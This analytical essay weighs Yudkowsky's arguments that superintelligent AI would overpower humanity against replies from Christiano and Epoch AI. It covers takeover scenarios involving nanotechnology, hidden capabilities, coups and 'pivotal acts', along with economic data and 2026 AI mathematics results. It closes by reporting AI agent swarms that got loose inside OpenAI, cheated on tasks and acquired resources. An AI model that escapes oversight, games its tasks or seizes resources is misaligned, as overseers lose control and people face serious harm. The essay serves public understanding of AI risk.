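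The research group Epoch AI, in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), found even the mathematical evidence weak. The five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. AI has since solved open research problems far beyond Olympiad level. The bet is modest evidence that Yudkowsky forecasts AI progress well, but has almost no bearing on whether economic output will rise before AI becomes dangerous.

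### "AGI Ruin"

In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky explained why he thought very high ability would decide the outcome. It is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think about any subject as people can, will kill everyone. Most of the list concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act as its makers intend. Points 1, 2, 6, 7 and 11 connect that problem to how powerful the AI must be.

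Point 1 of "AGI Ruin" is that human ability does not set an upper limit for AI. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, surpassed everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. Anyone who had expected it to slow down near the human level, for lack of better players to learn from, would have been wrong. Go is a favorable case, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the winner is always clear. The example shows that human knowledge need not limit an AI, but not how fast an AI would learn where each trial takes time and money.

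Point 2 is that a sufficiently capable mind with some way of affecting the world could acquire overwhelming power that doesn't depend on human industry. Yudkowsky usually illustrates this with molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that build things by placing molecules or atoms precisely. In his example, an AI with internet access obtains this technology and uses it to kill everyone at the same moment.

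Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He believes that physical analysis has shown the least that nanomachines could do, and that this would be enough to defeat humanity. A superintelligence might find something better but would not need to, so the argument still holds if an AI would choose another route. It loses its main support if the machines are impossible, or if designing them takes decades of experiments that no amount of thinking can replace.

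This point also explains much of his indifference to growth figures. An AI that needs human factories and customers has to take part in the economy, where its activity shows up in the statistics. If it can build what it needs by itself, it may never have to sell anything, so its activity might not appear in growth figures.

### Pivotal acts

Suppose one careful developer builds an AGI that does as it is told. Yudkowsky thought that other developers would catch up within months or a few years, and that one of them would build an AGI that kills everyone. According to point 6 of "AGI Ruin," the careful developer must therefore use its AGI for a "pivotal act," a single very large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much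 power a pivotal act would take.

Point 7 of "AGI Ruin" is that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop every rival project. If people already knew how to do this, they would not have to wait for AI. They can't, because the rivals don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are. The AI would have to do something people could not work out for themselves, and Yudkowsky thought an AI that could do so would be too capable to be safe through weakness alone. A chatbot that improved public debate with well-informed arguments would be safe enough, but he did not think it would prevent a less careful laboratory from finishing its work.

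Point 11 adds a difficulty about training. Developers usually let an AI try a task many times and reinforce what works. But a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, and people would notice the first failed attempt to destroy the world's chips. The AI would have to learn from cheap, safe tasks and then succeed at a huge, unfamiliar one. Its good behavior would have to carry over to that task too, with no chance to correct a fatal mistake.

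If this is right, a large supply of AI labor does not solve the problem, because a million safe assistants of ordinary ability still can't perform the act. Yudkowsky says little, though, about work that people know how to do but lack the staff for. Some alignment research might be work of this kind, a possibility Christiano emphasized.

### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with much of the list. He accepted that AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also thought it would probably take years, and might take only months, to go from AI with a large impact to an unrecognizable world.

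He disagreed about what would exist by then, because he expected AI systems to propose ideas, find the problems in them and suggest repairs well before any system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He thought a system could not easily hide its abilities while it waited for a chance to strike, since developers keep training AI to do impressive things, and that training would weed out systems that held back.

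Christiano therefore thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. He argued that safe AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking opportunities that a dangerous AI might otherwise use to grow. A laboratory able to destroy the world's chips could also dictate terms to every government, and governments would treat it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought ordinary political influence was unlikely to achieve as much, but was still more likely to work than Yudkowsky thought.

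He also thought point 11 described the wrong kind of system. Early AI would probably learn smaller tasks, with quick feedback on each, and then combine these skills to carry out major engineering projects in large collaborations that at first included many people. Nanotechnology might then come from a well-organized AI workforce rather than a single mind.

Christiano conceded that help from AI would not make the alignment problem go away. Faster research also brings dangerous systems closer, so his hope depends on alignment work gaining at least as much from AI labor as work on making AI more powerful does. He argued that checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it, which would let people use AI researchers they did not fully trust. It is plausible that checking is easier for a proof or a piece of code, but less clear for a claim that a new AI will stay obedient once it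 is able to take over.

### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defended the importance of AI labor more directly in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argued against leaders of AI companies who expect most of the benefit to come from automated research and development (R&D), but their view also conflicts with Yudkowsky's picture of a takeoff that barely shows up in the economy.

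From 1988 to 2022, output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute about a fifth of this growth, or 0.4 percentage points, to public and private R&D. Roughly half came from giving each worker more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest came from improvements like better management and learning on the job. American employers also spend about twenty times as much on all labor as on R&D labor. Automating ordinary work is therefore the way to create the most value with AI.

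They also expected research to be hard to automate fully. They reviewed fourteen tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as handling samples, operating equipment and directing studies. An AI that could do the whole job could do most other jobs too, so they expected waves of automation to disrupt the labor market before AI transformed science. AI's successes in mathematics do not refute their argument, because mathematics needs no laboratory.

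AI research itself might be an exception, since software can improve without new factories. Erdil and Barnett doubted that this could go on for long, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor were as poor a substitute for computing power in AI research as it is for equipment in American manufacturing, a speedup from software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of how easily one could replace the other in AI research.

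Their figures are good evidence about where companies will earn money from AI but weaker evidence about power, because a technology's economic value is not the same as what its owner could do with it. Nuclear weapons, for example, add almost nothing to output. The R&D figures also describe human researchers, so Yudkowsky can object to them as he objected to Hanson's growth record. The part of their case that does threaten his view is the claim that AI must master ordinary physical and office work before it can do research well. If so, people should see AI's effects everywhere long before anyone has a superintelligence.

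### Growth figures in 2026

So far the US figures show little sign of faster growth. In its November 2026 release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, close to the average of about 1.9% that Erdil and Barnett give for 1988 to 2022. Total US output grew at annual rates of 2.1% and 1.5% in the first two quarters, according to INDmoney's *US GDP Growth Slows to 1.5%* (2026), whereas doubling output in four years would take growth of about 19% a year.

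Official statistics miss some of what AI adds. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that they understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because they leave out value that Nvidia creates by designing chips that other companies make and sell abroad. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) put the output of the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the economy. They find that this output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. While such a sector is small, the economy as a whole can still grow at an ordinary rate.

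Growth of around 2% is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because he expected world output to stay near its trend until the end. But it is weak evidence for that view, since people who think AI will never matter much would have predicted the same. It is also consistent with Christiano's view, because his test has no deadline and output could still double in four years before it doubles in one. And it is consistent with the view of Erdil and Barnett, who expected automation to spread over several years or even decades.

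Investment is slightly better evidence for distinguishing the two sides. Epoch AI puts US investment in computing equipment at roughly $400 billion a year, nearly three times the 2023 level. In 2021 Christiano expected spending on AI to climb into the trillions before the end, along with revenues, and Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending has risen a long way toward Christiano's forecast, while US output grew at an ordinary rate in the first half of 2026, as Yudkowsky expected of the world economy.

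## 2025 and 2026: the book, nanotechnology and the limits set by experiment

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made their case to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if anyone builds it.

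In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the book's official online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence would most likely work out some technology at least as powerful as molecular nanotechnology, after which "humanity just loses." But they say this guess "isn't critical to the argument." The AI in the book's takeover story has no general ability to build things atom by atom. Nanotechnology does appear in Chapter 9, where the AI pushes its technology to the limits of physics. On another page, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the exact technologies in that chapter speculative.

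Nanotechnology had been Yudkowsky's usual example in "AGI Ruin" of how an AI could win. Without it, the argument holds even if a chemist shows that such machines can't work, but an AI that can't make what it needs from raw materials has to rely on ordinary factories and transport, at least for a while. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that the physical world is not a chessboard, where the smarter player can always find a way to win, and that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilization takes a long time. Kaveh, a physicist, is mainly criticizing a different scenario, *AI 2027*, but the objection applies to any AI that needs ordinary industry.

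A review in Lawfare concludes that the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### How much depends on quality of thinking

Some of Yudkowsky and Soares's other reasons for expecting a superintelligence to win have little to do with the quality of its thinking. They argue that, on existing computers, it could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, it would do twenty-seven years of human thinking in a day. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) also emphasizes speed, working memory and the ease of adding more chips, and claims that AI ability won't stop at the human level.

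In the supplement's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a civilization of copies of Marie Curie, John von Neumann, Steve Jobs and other exceptional people, all running 10,000 times faster than humans. None of them is smarter than the smartest humans. The civilization is a very talented and fast supply of AI labor, much like the copied experts in Shulman's 2008 scenario. Someone could find it frightening without believing that a mind far better than von Neumann's is possible.

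So the book's conclusion depends less on quality of thinking than Yudkowsky's 2013 ranking would suggest. But speed does little for a mind that is waiting for laboratory results. At 10,000 times human speed, a test that takes a week would feel like 190 years. Such a mind would benefit most from needing fewer tests, and better thinking should help with that. Yudkowsky and Soares have explained in detail why they think nanotechnology is possible, so it is a good case for judging how much better thinking would help.

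### Why better machines than cells may be possible

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument with ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. A ribosome joins amino acids into whatever chain a strand of RNA specifies. Algae, which contain ribosomes, are about a thousandth of a millimeter wide, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. They show that microscopic factories that copy themselves are possible. Proteins can also help make other materials, such as the mineral in bone. Yudkowsky and Soares think a designer could use ribosomes to make small tools, and those tools to make stronger and more precise ones.

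Yudkowsky and Soares argue that much better machines could be possible even though evolution hasn't found them, because natural selection searches slowly and can't plan. Even a mutation that increases reproduction by 3%, a large benefit, has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does, it takes around 768 generations in a population of 100,000. Improvements that need several changes at once are much harder. If one needs five genes, each present in 10% of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so the combination has almost no chance to spread.

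This leaves some strange designs in place. The nerve between a giraffe's brain and its throat is about fifteen feet long because it runs down the neck, around the main artery near the heart and back up. The route was direct in fish, and evolution lengthened it as necks grew. An engineer could move the nerve, but evolution would need several changes at once, each useless on its own.

Proteins are also weak compared with many engineering materials. The links along a protein's chain are strong, but much weaker forces hold the folded chain in shape. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that these forces are at least ten times weaker than the covalent bonds between carbon atoms in diamond, and possibly hundreds or thousands of times weaker. They think proteins evolved to be weakly folded because a small change to such a protein often produces a slightly different one that still works. A designer who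 can plan ahead doesn't need that tolerance for small changes and could use strong bonds throughout.

That is a good argument that biology is far from the limit for strength. It is less clear that stiff machines could replace proteins in every role, since many proteins work by changing shape.

In 1998 Robert Freitas, the author of *Nanomedicine*, tried to calculate how much better an artificial red blood cell could be than a natural one. His design is a thousandth of a millimeter across and stores oxygen in a container made of diamond or corundum, the mineral in sapphires. He calculated that the container could withstand 100,000 atmospheres of pressure, but designed it to be filled to only 1,000 to leave a wide safety margin. In theory, the cell would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural red blood cell of the same volume, and a person with these cells could hold their breath for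 about four hours. Nobody knows how to build one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work. They use it only to estimate how far biology is from the physical limit.

Freitas built on earlier work, including Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992). Drexler studied what machines could do if they placed individual atoms exactly where a design needed them, a process he called mechanosynthesis. One of his designs is a gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in the blood protein hemoglobin. He chose designs he could analyze over those likely to perform best. For example, his computers used sliding rods because these were easier to calculate than electronics. Even with these cautious choices, Yudkowsky and Soares say, the resulting factories could double in number every hour.

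### Is it mostly a thinking problem?

None of this shows how long it would take to build the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares say the work "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge," and they think the testing would not have to take very long. Their forecast depends heavily on this premise.

One reason to doubt it is the amount of computation needed to predict how molecules behave. Physicists know the equation for electrons in ordinary matter, but an exact solution has to cover every combination of positions the electrons could have. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Each needs three coordinates, for a total of 84. With only ten possible values for each coordinate, there are 10⁸⁴ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

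Physicists therefore use approximations, but accurate ones can still require a lot of computation. If a method takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons and its running time grows with the fourth power of their number, it would take about 19,000 years for 10,000 electrons. Drexler's gear has very roughly 10,000 outer electrons.

A smarter AI might find a much better approximation. *The Problem* mentions protein structure prediction as a field where AI passed the best humans almost as soon as it reached their level. The programs did this without solving the exact equation, but they learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and no similar data exist for machines that nobody has built. A designer can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing stiff, simple parts for which a rough calculation is enough, as Drexler did.

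Prototypes seem harder to avoid. A molecular factory would probably need several stages, with each set of tools building the next. If an AI had an 80% chance of getting each stage right the first time, it would have only an 11% chance of getting ten in a row right. It could test and repair each stage before moving on, but that would take laboratory time and give people more chances to notice. More than thirty years after *Nanosystems*, nobody has built the general-purpose factories it describes, so there is no record of how many tests they would need.

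Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. They compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast would cut the trip to 72 minutes rather than 18, because the hour in the store stays the same. But they argue that a clever enough shopper could also shorten that hour.

An AI might realize that old data already contain the answer, or it might find a quicker test. It could run many rough tests at once and do the extra thinking needed to untangle the results. It could order a single bacterium with the genes to make a long list of drugs, instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory one at a time. It could build a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was true.

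They give the Human Genome Project as an example of people removing such bottlenecks. The project was planned to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Better methods and equipment sped up the work, and most of the mapping took place in the last two years, though the whole project still took thirteen years.

Their other main example is general relativity. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so careful physicists could trust it before observations of the 1919 solar eclipse supported it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the wait for the eclipse held up no real progress. They are probably right, but Einstein had the Mercury data only because astronomers had spent decades collecting them. As in "That Alien Message," a better thinker learns more from the same observations, but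 someone must first make those observations. Their reply is convincing where existing data contain the answer, and weaker for new machines whose failures nobody has seen.

Some tests of molecular machines could be quick. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps a second, so an AI might need only seconds to see whether a molecular part worked. But it would first have to get someone to make the part, which could take days or weeks for each new version.

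### An estimate that almost nobody has made

Researchers could try to estimate how much testing nanotechnology would need, but Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that almost nobody is doing this. People have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how difficult particular technologies are.

Epoch AI uses as its example a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a "vast population of superhuman AI agents" to invent technologies radically faster than people could. A year or two into this process, the agents would probably have something like molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light. Yudkowsky's forecast is similar, but Cotra's depends on the number of agents as well as their ability. Epoch AI points out that such a forecast assumes the main obstacle is a shortage of extremely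 good workers, which may or may not be true.

It suggests choosing one technology and specifying how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they can use. A researcher would then estimate how long the job would take. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labor. He found that the system could double in size in weeks.

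This kind of work has sometimes succeeded. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, forty-one years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that including the failures might make the record look much worse.

Epoch AI also proposes a thought experiment that bears on Yudkowsky's claim, involving a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the top human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. If they could build nanotechnology in a few years, a large enough supply of AI labor would be sufficient, and smarter AIs would only get there sooner. If they couldn't, the next question would be whether they could do it with unlimited laboratories. If they still failed, that would suggest they needed better ideas. Nobody has done this analysis for nanotechnology.

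Epoch AI agrees with Yudkowsky that economic output can be a poor guide here. Even if AI multiplied world output a hundredfold, no one could infer from that figure whether nanotechnology existed.

### Evidence from 2026

Mathematicians don't need laboratories, so their field shows what AI can do without waiting for experiments. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AIs, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and considers the best AI systems superhuman at finding such solutions.

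The most famous of these is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that helps describe how often prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In March, Tao had said that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

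*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes working with Claude. He planned to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler problem, and he guided Claude to the right setting for the full one. Claude then "far outpaced" him and made dozens of suggestions that left him in awe. This sounds like better thinking, not just more of it. But the proof also took an enormous amount of work, since it ran to 17 million lines of computer-checked code, probably more than people had ever written in that language.

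OpenAI's results from October are better evidence that the quality of thinking matters more than the number of agents. The company released 372 full or partial solutions to open problems, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single AI agent produced almost all of them, each from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, calculate that each solution took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, which is too little for a team of 10,000 agents to have worked on each problem.

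Speed still helped. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took between one and twenty million tokens. Twenty million tokens is about fifteen million words, which would take a person most of a working year to say aloud. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, and the model failed on roughly nine out of ten. It could attempt so many only because each attempt cost little.

Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by calling the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI." *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) notes that Yudkowsky had named it as a dangerous threshold beforehand. He compared the news to a private company making a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not enriched enough for a weapon but is a sign that weapons-grade material might follow. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test,"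 including the design of better AI.

That condition matters for nanotechnology because someone has to build a molecular machine before anyone can test it fully, whereas a computer can check a proof and a company can test a new AI by running it. So even on Yudkowsky's reading, success in mathematics leads to nanotechnology mainly through smarter AI. Williams raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that an AI might solve the hardest problems in those fields but struggle to plan a wedding.

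Snider finds the same result encouraging. Claude became superhuman at mathematical research before AI had broad autonomy in the real world, so people may be able to use such systems for alignment research while the systems are still safe. This contradicts Yudkowsky's view that an AI able to do what people can't would be too dangerous to use. A commenter replied that lasting alignment may be much harder than the Riemann hypothesis, or may not exist.

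The new mathematics has not yet changed much outside the field. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's October results, although he expected some once mathematicians understood the ideas.

In a post reviewing the year since the book's publication, MIRI's leaders gave a prominent place to large teams of AI agents (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). They described swarms that got loose inside OpenAI and worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They presented this as a sign of danger, although it involved many cooperating agents and no single superhuman mind.
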